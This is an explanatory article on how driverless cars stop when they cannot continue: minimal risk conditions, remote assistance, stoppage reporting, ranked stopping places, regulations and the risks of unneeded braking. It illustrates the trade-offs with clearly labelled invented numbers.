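# Overcautious stalling and minimal-risk fallbacks in automated driving

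## What does a driverless car do when it cannot carry on?

A driverless car uses hardware and software to drive itself on public roads with nobody at the controls. Companies run these cars mostly as taxis, called robotaxis, and some fleets are now large. Waymo (2026) reported tens of thousands of paid driverless trips a day in California in a filing to the state's regulator of passenger services. A human driver in difficulty can creep forward, wave to somebody or take a chance, but a driverless car has fewer options. Its developers design it to stop as a last resort when it cannot or should not continue.

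When a power cut puts out the traffic lights at a San Francisco junction, a Waymo car treats the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. In some cases, though, the car first sends a request to Waymo's remote staff to confirm that it may go, and it stands still until they answer. The answer usually comes quickly, but in the blackout of 20 December 2025 requests came in faster than staff could handle them, and some cars stayed stopped at dark junctions. Waymo attributes those stops to the backlog of requests and reports no fault in the cars.

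News reports tend to call any stop like this "freezing". The word covers at least three kinds of event with different causes and remedies, and engineers and regulators have developed separate terms for them.

### Who has to act

Most of that vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International is an association of vehicle engineers, and people in the field call the document by its number, J3016.

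J3016 starts from the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, and responding to what happens on it. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can do all of this work on a sustained basis. Nearly every ADS is designed to work only in certain places and conditions, which make up its operational design domain (ODD). An ODD might be motorways in slow traffic and fair weather or, for a robotaxi, certain districts of one city up to a certain speed.

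J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a person drives, with more or less help. From Level 3 upwards, the ADS does all the driving while it is switched on, and these levels differ mainly in who must act when it can't continue. J3016 calls this action the fallback. A failure that prevents the system from driving reliably, or an exit from the ODD, triggers it.

At Level 3, a person in the driver's seat or at a remote station is responsible for the fallback. They need not watch the road, but must respond when the system issues a request to intervene. SAE International gives the example of a system for motorway traffic jams that comes upon a crash scene. The system alerts the person and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person takes over and steers around the wreckage, so the car does not have to stop. If the person has fallen asleep, some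 vehicles will brake to a halt in their lane, but J3016 classes that as a "failure mitigation strategy", which is a function of the vehicle and not part of the fallback.

At Levels 4 and 5 the system must perform the fallback itself, and anyone on board is a passenger. A Level 4 car that develops a serious fault in a city centre might put on its hazard lights, move to the side of the road, park and summon help. Unlike Level 4, Level 5 has no ODD limits, but even a Level 5 car would pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm. The events that follow do not require a Level 5 car. A robotaxi that serves part of a city with nobody ready to take over is a Level 4 vehicle.

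### What "minimal risk" means

When a Level 4 system performs the fallback, the car ends up in a minimal risk condition (MRC). SAE International's J3016 defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that a person or an automated driving system (ADS) brings about through the fallback to make a crash less likely "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued". The driving that leads there is the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). J3016 has no entry for the manoeuvre, but ISO's *Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) describes it as the system's automated fallback response. The simplest types it lists are a straight stop and a stop in lane.

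"Minimal" here means the least risky of the options open at that moment, which depends on the vehicle, the fault and the road. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, gives the examples of a motorway car with a minor sensor fault, which might roll gently onto the hard shoulder, and a slow city shuttle with a broken forward laser sensor, which might halt at once. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) note that an MRC can still carry more risk than people accept, so they don't call it a "safe state". In earlier simulations, several members of the same group had a remotely driven car lose its connection and brake in a straight line on an urban road with another vehicle behind. They judged that fallback unsafe, given their assumptions about braking and reaction times.

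It is also unclear how good a stop must be to count as an MRC. J3016 allows the car to stop in its current path, and lets the characteristics of the stop vary with the type of failure. In a 2022 blog post, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society argued that this makes the definition circular. It reasoned that if an MRC is whatever state a system can reach in the circumstances, then every system that stops has reached one, and any Level 3 system that stops in its lane when the driver fails to respond is Level 4.

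The post proposes splitting the term into the condition a system can attain and the condition one should expect from a sound system in that vehicle on that road. Suppose a collision with a deer knocks out a car's sensors, so that it can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can attain. The expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, because the vehicle could have got there, so the system has failed even though it chose well among its remaining options. A broken driveshaft is different, since no driver could reach the shoulder either. SAE International's 2021 wording lacks this distinction, so under it an operator can fairly describe a car stopped in a live lane as having reached an MRC.

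### Three events that look like freezing

A fallback stop follows a fault or an exit from the ODD. It is the only one of the three events that is formally an MRC, and only if the ADS still works well enough to carry out the fallback. If the car loses both its main and backup power, or its computers fail outright, it may stop where it happens to be. J3016 classes that as failure mitigation, although the two kinds of stop can look the same, with the car standing in its lane with its hazard lights on.

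A pause for remote assistance happens while the ADS is working and, normally, while the car is inside its ODD. The Waymo cars at the dark junctions are an example. Under J3016, all operation inside the ODD without a relevant system failure is routine operation, so such a pause involves no fallback and does not end in an MRC, however long it lasts. This makes no difference to a bus driver stuck behind the car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority warned the state in workshop slides that hazardous unplanned stops "are not all 'minimal risk condition' events" and called for broader data (SFCTA, 2023).

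Unneeded braking, which drivers often call phantom braking, is braking for a threat that isn't there. The car may slow sharply and then drive on without stopping. Under J3016, braking for other road users is part of ordinary driving. Doing so by mistake is an error in ordinary driving, so it isn't an MRC either. The danger is mostly that a following vehicle will hit the car from behind, and that risk depends a lot on the headway, the time gap between one vehicle and the next.

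When a driverless car brakes for a shadow or stands still in front of a harmless object, often nothing in it has broken. Engineers treat such hazards as a matter of safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of the international standard ISO 21448. SOTIF concerns systems that work as built but aren't good enough for the situation. The underlying shortcoming, in specification or performance, is called a functional insufficiency.

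### Help from a distance

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless car when its ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. It doesn't include steering or braking the car in real time over a radio link, which is called remote driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a car cannot get past unannounced roadworks, so a remote worker draws a new path around them and the car drives that path by itself. Waymo's confirmation request is a narrow form of remote assistance in which the ADS already has an intended action and a staff member confirms whether it is right. If advice doesn't get the car moving, company staff, a tow truck or a first responder moves it manually, which is called retrieval.

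Brettin and colleagues identify a gap in this arrangement. J3016 does not directly address remote help for a car that has left its ODD, for instance one that needs guidance through roadworks its system was not designed to handle. If the connection fails partway through, the car loses the human's help while the ADS is outside the conditions in which anyone can rely on it to stop well. They propose letting cars use remote help only where a dedicated onboard system could still perform an MRM.

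### What California counts

Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, needed something they could count and at first proposed that operators report every minimal risk condition (MRC). Operators replied that the state requires the MRC as a feature and that many such events don't indicate a problem. The term was also a problem for the Commission because the definition it quoted from state regulations described a "low-risk operating condition" without mentioning a stop or the operational design domain (ODD).

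The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) introduced the term "stoppage event" for when a car has stopped and can't proceed without outside assistance, whether from remote staff, a crew on the spot or a firefighter. The stop must last at least two minutes to count in reports on individual events, and at least 30 seconds to count in fleet totals. Waymo also uses the two-minute threshold when it gives a count. The time is counted from when the car stops, even if it first stopped for an ordinary reason, so a car that halts at a red light and then can't move off on green has been in a stoppage event since it halted. A car that a bystander has immobilised by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, a practice called coning, would seem to qualify too.

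A driverless car that waits at a red light, gives way or picks up passengers doesn't count as unable to carry on. Neither does one that waits ten minutes in a jam and then gets going without help, or one that brakes unnecessarily and then drives on.

The "unable to proceed" part of the test is hard to apply. Waymo argues that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the advice it received, and says its count may include stops at a congested merge or behind another stationary vehicle. The count also includes cars that staff retrieved from places out of the flow of traffic. The total number of stoppage events is therefore a poor guide to how many cars had broken down or how many were in anybody's way.

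The terminology is still changing. In December 2025 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a taxonomy of stopped conditions (AVSC, 2025). ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international counterpart of J3016, is marked for revision.

### False alarms and misses

In another of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to go on. The stop was a false alarm. The opposite error, a miss, would be driving into a real obstacle after mistaking it for a bag.

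A kitchen smoke alarm set to sound at the faintest trace of smoke will go off for burnt toast, while one set to sound only at thick smoke will miss the first minutes of a smouldering fire. No setting prevents both errors, because burnt toast and a fire that has just started can produce the same amount of smoke.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the smoke alarm gives each whiff of smoke a score. Toast scores 0 on average and fire scores 2, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

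| Alarm sounds above | False alarms (share of toast) | Misses (share of fires) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% |

Moving the threshold lowers one error and raises the other wherever the two sets of scores overlap. A better detector can lower both. If a new sensor separates fire from toast so well that fires score 4 on average, a threshold of 2 makes both error rates about 2%. In a car, that improvement has to come from perception, through sharper sensors or software that is better at telling a bag from a rock.

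The right threshold for stopping depends on how much harm each error does. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *M* the harm from a miss and *F* the harm from a false alarm. The average harm is *p* × *M* if the car carries on and (1 − *p*) × *F* if it stops, so stopping does less harm whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If hitting a person is 999 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the car should stop when the probability is above one in a thousand.

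A car that follows this rule will stop for many bags, partly because harmless objects far outnumber dangerous ones. With the better detector above, a car that met 10,000 harmless objects and 10 dangerous ones would stop needlessly about 230 times and rightly about 10 times. Whether that is worthwhile depends on *F*, which the formula treats as known. On an empty street a needless stop wastes a few seconds, but the same stop across the exit of a fire station, or just ahead of a lorry that is following too closely, can have much worse consequences.

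Remote assistance partly avoids the trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards. A person who recognises the bag adds information that the software lacked, so the false alarm ends without the car having to accept more misses. However, the car stands in the road while it waits for an answer, and the wait grows when many cars need help at once.

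## Which stopping places count as safe, and how does the car choose?

A driverless car can be in a minimal risk condition (MRC) on a motorway's hard shoulder or in its middle lane, although passing traffic is far more likely to hit it in the lane. J3016 does not specify where the car should stop. Standards bodies and regulators have since written a good deal about how the car should stop, less about where, and very little about how it should drive off again.

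### How a stop unfolds

ISO published ISO 23793-1, the first part of its standard on the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), in July 2024. It applies to light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 and divides the manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. In a straight stop (type 1), the car brakes to a halt in the direction it is heading. In an in-lane stop (type 2), it also steers to stay within its lane. On a bend, a straight stop can carry the car over the lane line.

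Part 1 sets requirements and tests for only these two types. A shoulder stop is harder, because the car may have to find a gap in the traffic, cross one or more lanes and check that the shoulder is clear. ISO is covering it in a second part, which was still a draft when Kröger and Brettin (2026) reviewed the rules in *Automated vehicles*.

ISO describes the process as a series of states. The automated driving system (ADS) is active until something triggers the manoeuvre, which ends in the MRC. The next state is "sustained standstill management", which means keeping the car where it is, and the last is manual driving. A person can take over during the manoeuvre. The type of manoeuvre can also change partway, as it would need to if the car were heading for the shoulder and the way turned out to be blocked.

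The standard has a clause on triggering conditions, but its scope excludes how an ADS detects a failure and decides to start the manoeuvre. ISO's reason is that many cases can start one and the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. Two compliant cars could therefore respond differently to the same fault, with one stopping and the other driving on.

Wolfgang Kröger of ETH Zurich and Leon Johann Brettin of the Technical University of Braunschweig have tried to fill in that classification for privately owned cars. They collected almost 30 reasons for starting the manoeuvre and sorted them into three groups:

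- Driving failures inside the operational design domain (ODD), such as a crash, a dead power supply, a lost radio link or flash ice.
- Reaching the limits of the ODD, for instance when no driver takes over at the boundary.
- Events that the designers did not consider or whose size they underestimated, which include misbehaviour by the passengers.

Kröger and Brettin don't claim that the list is complete, but it is useful because the cause often determines what the car can still do. A car whose steering has failed can't reach the shoulder, while one that has driven into a fog bank probably can.

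### Parking or stopping in the path

*Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), from an industry group called the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, divides stops into "park vehicle" and "stop-in-path". A car that can't finish its trip can park if it still steers, brakes, accelerates and detects objects well enough to leave the driving lane. Otherwise, it makes a controlled stop in its lane. After some failures, the car needs neither because backup systems let it finish the trip, perhaps at a lower speed or only on certain kinds of road.

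The consortium prefers parking but lists cases in which stopping in the path is the better or only option. If the main power supply fails in stop-and-go traffic, the car's reserve power may run out before anyone lets it across to the side. A broken axle can also rule out parking, as can a fallen tree that blocks both the road and the shoulder. All of these stops count as MRCs.

If an insect swarm blinds several sensors at once and the car stops, the consortium counts the stop as failure mitigation, because the swarm has disabled the automated driving system itself. According to the document's section on passenger emergency stops, such a stop is neither a minimal risk condition (MRC) nor failure mitigation, but the document's summary includes that section among the conditions for a valid MRC.

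Since any car may end up stopping in its path, the consortium wants every car to be able to make a controlled stop at all times. A car that can reach 120 km/h should keep enough power in reserve to brake from that speed, and whatever holds it still afterwards should work without power. The document doesn't specify when a car should give up trying to park, and the consortium asks standards developers to write acceptance criteria for that decision. Without them, a manufacturer could defend either stopping in the lane just short of a lay-by or driving on for a kilometre on failing power to find a better place.

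### Ranking the places

Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who wrote the Stanford Center for Internet and Society post on the circular definition of the MRC, thinks the term itself is ambiguous. He separates the condition a car can attain from the one it should attain. He has also proposed a hierarchy of places that might count as minimal risk, depending on the circumstances, which runs from stopping in place, through an active lane, a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder and a car park, to the front of a hospital emergency department. The hospital is presumably there for a passenger who has fallen ill and would be a poor choice for most other stops, so the order can't be the same for every stop.

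For Smith, a car should at minimum stop outside any active lane, unless the road or some part of the vehicle other than the ADS prevents it. A worse design doesn't lower this standard, so a car that stops in its lane because its designers gave the ADS too little backup power fails to meet it.

Smith's floor is stricter than the consortium's approach to the car stuck in traffic on reserve power. The consortium accepts the lane stop as an MRC, but under Smith's floor that would depend on whether a larger reserve would have got the car to the side. Smith concedes that the line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle is difficult to draw. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either, and its classification might depend on whether a conventional car would have the same part. This is a serious practical difficulty, because whether a given stop qualifies could depend on how a manufacturer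 divides up its components.

BSI, the British standards body, has produced a ranking of its own. García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, give it as follows, from the lowest risk to the highest:

1. designated parking areas
2. lay-bys
3. hard shoulders
4. soft shoulders
5. side roads
6. bus or cycle lanes
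7. stops in a lane that block traffic completely

The ranking is a starting point, since the risk of each place also depends on its geometry, the weather, traffic density, the number of passengers and the type of cargo. BSI combines the manoeuvre and the final stop into a single "minimal risk event", so the danger of getting to a place counts along with the danger of being stopped there.

Many roads have no good place for a car to stop. The shoulder may be too narrow or hemmed in by a barrier. García and colleagues propose two kinds of new stopping place. An emergency refuge lane would lie beyond the hard shoulder and hold several cars in a row. A safe harbour would be a small parking area at a junction, away from the main carriageway. The refuge lane would be easier to reach, but it would be more exposed to traffic and hold fewer cars than the safe harbour. A damaged car might not get as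 far as the harbour.

To work out the dimensions of a refuge lane, the team had drivers pull in behind a parked car at 10, 20 and 30 km/h, ten times at each speed in each of three ordinary cars. They set the upper limit at 30 km/h because they assumed a car in trouble would already be driving slowly along the shoulder. Since people with good eyesight drove the cars, the trials help with sizing the bays but can't show how reliably an automated car with a failing sensor would get into one.

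### What the regulations require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is the longest-standing international rule here, but it covers only the approval of automated lane keeping systems. These are Level 3 systems, so the first fallback is for the driver to take over. The regulation's current series of amendments took effect in January 2023.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 (European Commission, 2022) covers fully automated vehicles, so its rules can't depend on a driver. García and colleagues cite it as one of the regulations that limit speed and acceleration during the manoeuvre. Kröger and Brettin quote its rule that a stopped vehicle may move again only after the system's self-checks, an on-board or remote operator, or both have confirmed that the cause of the MRC "is no longer present". If a manufacturer's safety concept includes a remote operator,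 the car must show that operator its interior and surroundings, and the operating manual must explain how to take over after a stop.

A European Commission amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added more specific rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The car must go straight to an MRC when the system recognises misuse or damage. It need not do so if it only appears to have left its ODD, for example because of a brief positioning error, and then turns out to be inside it. It may leave the MRC once a driver has switched it to manual mode and drives it. The feature must also avoid "any negative effect on safety and traffic flow" in its parking area, which covers obstructions as well as crashes.

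On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle standards approved global rules for driverless vehicles, which are not yet in force. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (The Korea Herald) reports that there were two votes because two international agreements are involved. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement, under which countries recognise each other's approvals, took part and agreed unanimously. The United States, China and Canada were among 13 countries that voted to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no such recognition.

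The version under the 1958 agreement is draft UN Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that the draft will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. A UN official told AFP he expected the rules to take effect that month.

The UN text uses the term "mitigated risk condition", which has the same initials as the older term but doesn't imply that the risk is the lowest available. The text requires an MRC in certain circumstances but doesn't specify how the car should reach it or where it should stop. Draft guidance, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a catalogue entry on one of the drafting papers, adds that the car should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. Its examples of acceptable end states include stopping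 in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking spot. These cover nearly the full range of Smith's hierarchy, but the summary gives no order of preference.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises an April 2026 proposal by SAE International to make clear in the guidance that a car leaving its ODD must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not a person is available to take over. In a comment on reporting that month, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE noted that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe stopping place. The regulation also doesn't require a manufacturer to report that a car reached an MRC in one. A manufacturer must report a failure to reach an MRC when one was necessary, but a car that stops under control in the fast lane may have reached one.

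A proposed UN amendment from May 2026, listed in the GlobalAutoRegs catalogue, sets deceleration at 4 m/s² in two table rows that specify fallback to an MRC. At that rate a car needs about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and about 8 seconds and 140 metres from 120 km/h. A car that stops in its lane therefore depends on its steering and sensors for a few more seconds, whereas driving to the next exit could take minutes, during which the fault may get worse.

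### Getting out of the stopped state

Once the car has stopped, the car or a person has to decide whether it stays there. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for this decision in EU, German, Swiss or US regulations or in the main safety standards. The general requirements also differ somewhat. ISO 23793-1 requires human interaction before a car resumes operation after a minimal risk condition (MRC), while the EU condition appears to accept the car's own checks. A car that stopped for a fog bank could leave under the EU condition once its self-checks confirmed that the fog had lifted, but the ISO standard would require a person to be involved.

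If a fault persists, the EU condition, read literally, would keep a car with a broken sensor standing in a live lane even if it could creep to the shoulder, because the cause of the stop is still present. Kröger and Brettin found nothing on how to get such a car off the road, and nothing on partial failures such as the loss of a backup power supply while the main one still works. Separate local and state rules determine who must remove a stalled robotaxi. National law goes a little further in assigning roles. In Germany, a remote operator checks the manoeuvres the car proposes for returning to traffic and can suggest another. In Switzerland, if the system can't leave the MRC by itself, only a driver on the spot may move the car.

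The operator can leave the car where it is, send it back into traffic, or have it drive slowly to a better place. There is a strong reason to move a car stopped in a motorway lane, but the connection may drop halfway, the fault may make the car swerve into the next lane, or the car may surprise drivers who expected it to stay put. On a hard shoulder, it is often safer to leave the car where it is. Even after the rain that stopped it has passed, rejoining fast traffic may be riskier than waiting. In towns, traffic is slower and drivers are more used to stationary cars, but Kröger and Brettin still think the operator should try to get the car out of the lane.

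The operator must make this choice largely on data from the car that has just failed, perhaps while overseeing several other cars and after a long idle period. Kröger and Brettin expect operators to make mistakes, and they see a paradox in asking a person to rescue a system meant to remove human error.

To see how such cases might develop, they worked through each of five causes on their list as a tree of yes-or-no questions, in two sessions with at most eight knowledgeable participants. In most cases the car could reach an MRC safely. In some it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its design limits. The branches have no probabilities, so the exercise shows which outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

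Some branches leave the operator to choose between a dangerous place to stand and a dangerous drive away from it. Kröger and Brettin suggest that this problem may need to be addressed before the trip. If the minimal-risk manoeuvre on a given road could only end in an unacceptable place, the road should perhaps be left out of the ODD, even if the ADS can drive it perfectly well. A long bridge with no shoulder would be an obvious candidate. Applied strictly, the rule would also close many narrow streets to driverless cars, so the threshold for an unacceptable place matters a good deal, but they decline to set one.

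### The choice as a calculation

Kröger and Brettin's comparison of options also includes no real probabilities, so the following numbers are invented. A car has stopped in a motorway lane and help is 20 minutes away. Each minute, there is a 0.1% chance that another vehicle hits it. Its chance of getting through all 20 minutes is 0.999^20, or about 98%, so its risk of being hit while it waits is about 2%.

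The car could instead drive to the shoulder despite its weakened sensor. Suppose the drive carries a 0.3% risk of a crash and waiting on the shoulder for the same 20 minutes adds 0.1%. The total is 0.4%, a fifth of the risk of staying, so the car should move.

More generally, moving is better as long as the risk of the drive is smaller than the difference between the risks of the two waits. Here that difference is about 1.9%, and above it the choice flips. The length of the wait matters a great deal:

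| Wait for help | Risk if the car stays in the lane | Risk if it drives to the shoulder and waits | The car should stay if the drive's risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.2% | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| 20 minutes | 2.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| 60 minutes | 5.8% | 0.6% | 5.5% |

With these numbers, the break-even wait is a little over three minutes. If a remote worker can clear the problem faster than that, the car does better to stay in the lane. A stop that was right at first can therefore become wrong while the car waits for an answer.

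This calculation also counts all crashes as equally harmful. If hitting a stationary car, in the lane or on the shoulder, does three times as much harm as a crash during the slow drive, the 20-minute threshold rises from 1.9% to about 5.6%. A moving car can also cause severe harm, as a Cruise robotaxi did when it pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

The risk of driving to a stopping place is the hardest figure to obtain, because the system has to estimate it with the equipment that has just failed. A car with a weakened side sensor may be unable to measure how weak the sensor is. If it overestimates the danger, it will stay in the lane too often, and if it underestimates the danger, it will set off when it should have stayed.

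Even with perfect figures, the calculation covers only crashes that involve the car. It gives no weight to delays for other people, although García and colleagues argue that an MRC should also keep disruption to traffic low. On a quiet single-lane street, the chance of being hit might be 0.001% a minute, or 0.02% over 20 minutes. That is far below a 0.3% risk for the drive to the kerb, so the calculation favours staying put. The result would be the same with a full bus or an ambulance waiting behind the car.

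## When is braking without cause itself a hazard?

A car that stops in a bad place endangers the traffic around it, and so does a car that brakes hard on an open road for a threat that isn't there. Often no part of the braking car is faulty, so the problem falls outside the main safety standard for vehicle electronics.

### Hazards without a fault

That standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a short circuit that applies the brakes. ISO 21448 covers hazardous behaviour that occurs without any such fault, in braking aids for family cars as well as in robotaxis. Its aim is safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the "absence of unreasonable risk" from functional insufficiencies, a definition quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). In July 2026, the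 US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), borrowed the term "functional insufficiency" for a letter about robotaxis.

A functional insufficiency does no harm until the car meets a situation that exposes it, which ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control system whose radar has too narrow a view on bends. The system works as intended on a straight road, but on a bend the radar misses a slower vehicle ahead and the car fails to slow down.

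Unneeded braking can follow the same sequence. Suppose a camera system sometimes mistakes a dark shadow for an object. A bridge's shadow on a sunny day is the triggering condition, and hard braking is the hazardous behaviour. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the surrounding traffic, such as whether a lorry is close behind.

ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. With the bridge, the division might look like this:

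| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car passes under the bridge on a dull day without braking | The car brakes for the bridge's shadow, and the developers have seen it do so in tests |
| **Unknown** | The car copes with a kind of bridge that nobody tested | The car brakes for a reflection that nobody thought of |

Developers can address known hazardous scenarios by improving the software or restricting where the system operates. For unknown ones, they have to show statistically that the car will encounter them rarely enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 sets no numerical threshold for this but suggests 16 methods of evaluating the remaining risk.

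### From needless braking to a crash

Engineers can find hazardous behaviours by considering what happens if the car does something it is supposed to do too little, too much or not at all. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) applies this method to braking for a stationary vehicle. The car hits the vehicle ahead if it brakes too little, and another vehicle hits it from behind if it brakes too much.

Safety models don't always treat false braking as a hazard. In the simplified model in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), it at most annoys the driver. The paper notes that in reality it can injure the people on board and cause a serious crash with a following vehicle.

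*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes, for automatic emergency braking, the step in ISO 21448 that screens which behaviours need further work. Engineers can drop a behaviour if each hazard it creates is generally controllable or injures nobody. Unneeded braking can lead to a rear-end collision or make people on board fall. Rear-end collisions are neither generally controllable nor harmless, so unneeded braking needs further work.

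The risk of braking without cause has three parts. Exposure is the chance that somebody is in a position to be harmed when the car brakes, usually because a vehicle is following closely. Controllability is whether the following driver can avoid the crash, and severity is how bad the crash is if they can't. ISO 26262 combines these three factors into a letter grade. SOTIF analysis doesn't use the grade, according to *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023), but an annex to ISO 21448 uses the factors as probabilities.

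Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the driver behind. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed and the one in front brakes. The following driver notices after some reaction time and then brakes just as hard for just as long. The gap between the cars shrinks by

*speed lost by the front car* × *reaction time*

and the cars collide if this is more than the gap they started with. The speed lost is the braking rate multiplied by how long the braking lasts, so a short jab at the brakes is much less dangerous than a full stop. The table assumes that both cars start at 50 km/h, that the front car brakes at 6 m/s², which is hard, and that the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react.

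| The front car brakes for | Speed lost | Gap lost | The cars collide if the headway is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 11 km/h | 4.5 m | 0.3 seconds |
| 1 second | 22 km/h | 9 m | 0.6 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 43 km/h | 18 m | 1.3 seconds |
| 2.3 seconds (a full stop) | 50 km/h | 21 m | 1.5 seconds |

A driver following one second behind has time to cope if the car ahead brakes for one second, but not if it brakes for two. The danger is greater than the table suggests if the following vehicle is a loaded lorry that brakes less well than the car. Severity also depends on the type of vehicle behind, since an impact that dents a car's bumper can throw a motorcyclist onto the road.

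Braking can also be a hazard when it is a deliberate fallback. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) says that under ISO 21448, a fallback that can't deal safely with foreseeable traffic is a flaw in the system's specification, even if the car does exactly what was specified.

### How often is too often

Whether a rate of unneeded braking is tolerable depends partly on how rare real emergencies are. The following figures are invented. A system classifies 1,000 objects a mile and wrongly flags one in ten million as a threat, so it brakes hard without cause once every 10,000 miles. Real emergencies come up once every 100,000 miles, and the system brakes hard for 99% of them. Over a million miles, it brakes hard 100 times without cause and 9.9 times for real emergencies, so only about 9% of its hard braking is justified.

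The detector in this example is very accurate, but harmless objects outnumber real emergencies by a hundred million to one. For even half of the hard braking to be justified, the developers would have to cut false alarms tenfold, to one in a hundred million judgements. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would still brake wrongly once a day, compared with ten times a day at the original rate.

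However, the 9% figure doesn't show whether the system is safe enough, because most needless brakings hurt nobody. Under ISO 21448, developers set an acceptance criterion, the level of remaining risk they will tolerate. The criterion can be qualitative, although *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds that the standard heavily promotes quantitative criteria. Two common principles are that the new system should be at least as safe as what it replaces and that it should prevent more harm than it causes.

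For emergency braking, the standard's worked example bases the limit on how often human drivers cause rear-end crashes. Developers divide the total distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end crashes, and the system may brake without cause at most once in that distance. Suppose, again with an invented number, that human drivers have one such crash every 500,000 miles. The system above brakes without cause every 10,000 miles, which is 50 times as often as the limit allows.

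Betschinske and colleagues note that this yardstick is conservative because it treats each needless braking as a crash. ISO 21448 lets developers correct for that with the three factors. Suppose another vehicle is following closely in 20% of cases, and its driver reacts too late in 5% of those. If every resulting crash is severe enough to count, 1% of needless brakings end in a crash. The system then causes one crash per million miles, half the human rate. If each real emergency would otherwise have ended in a crash, it also prevents about ten over the same distance. A system can therefore pass easily even if 91% of its hard brakings are needless.

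The result depends heavily on that 1%. If the true figure were 10%, the system would cause about as many crashes as it prevented. Betschinske and colleagues, citing earlier work by Putze and others, warn that such probabilities can depend on the system itself, because an automated car influences the situations it gets into. For example, if a hesitant car tempts other drivers to follow more closely, its exposure will be higher than figures from ordinary traffic suggest.

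The developers then have to show that the car meets the criterion. If they allow no unneeded braking during the test, they need to drive about three times the average distance the criterion requires between events to reach 95% confidence. The uncorrected criterion of one braking per 500,000 miles therefore requires 1.5 million miles without a false alarm. The 1% correction loosens the criterion to one per 5,000 miles and shortens the test to 15,000 miles. Even so, the example system, which brakes wrongly every 10,000 miles on average, would have only a 22% chance of finishing the test without an event. The developers could choose a longer test that permits a few events, but they have to choose before they start, because extending a failed test until the car passes would raise the chance of approving a bad system.

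### What the remedies give up

A common remedy is to require a second sensor to agree before the car brakes hard. In the invented example, suppose the second sensor wrongly confirms one false alarm in a hundred and correctly confirms 99% of real threats. Over a million miles with 10 emergencies, needless brakings drop from 100 to 1, and the share of hard brakings that are justified rises from 9% to about 91%. But the car now misses roughly 2% of emergencies instead of 1%.

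Requiring two sensors to agree before braking reduces false alarms only if the sensors make different mistakes. Betschinske and colleagues warn against relying on redundancy when components share a weakness. If a shadow fools two cameras in the same way, they are no better than one. Letting either sensor trigger the brakes alone would miss fewer emergencies but cause more false alarms. Majority voting among three sensors can reduce both kinds of error, but it requires more hardware and still depends on the sensors failing independently.

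Developers can also have the car wait a moment to check that the object is still there, since a flicker in the sensor data often vanishes within a fraction of a second. At 50 km/h, though, a car covers 7 metres in half a second. If it had just enough room to stop at 6 m/s², it would hit the obstacle at about 33 km/h after waiting that long. Uber's engineers went further and had their test car hold back hard braking to avoid false alarms.

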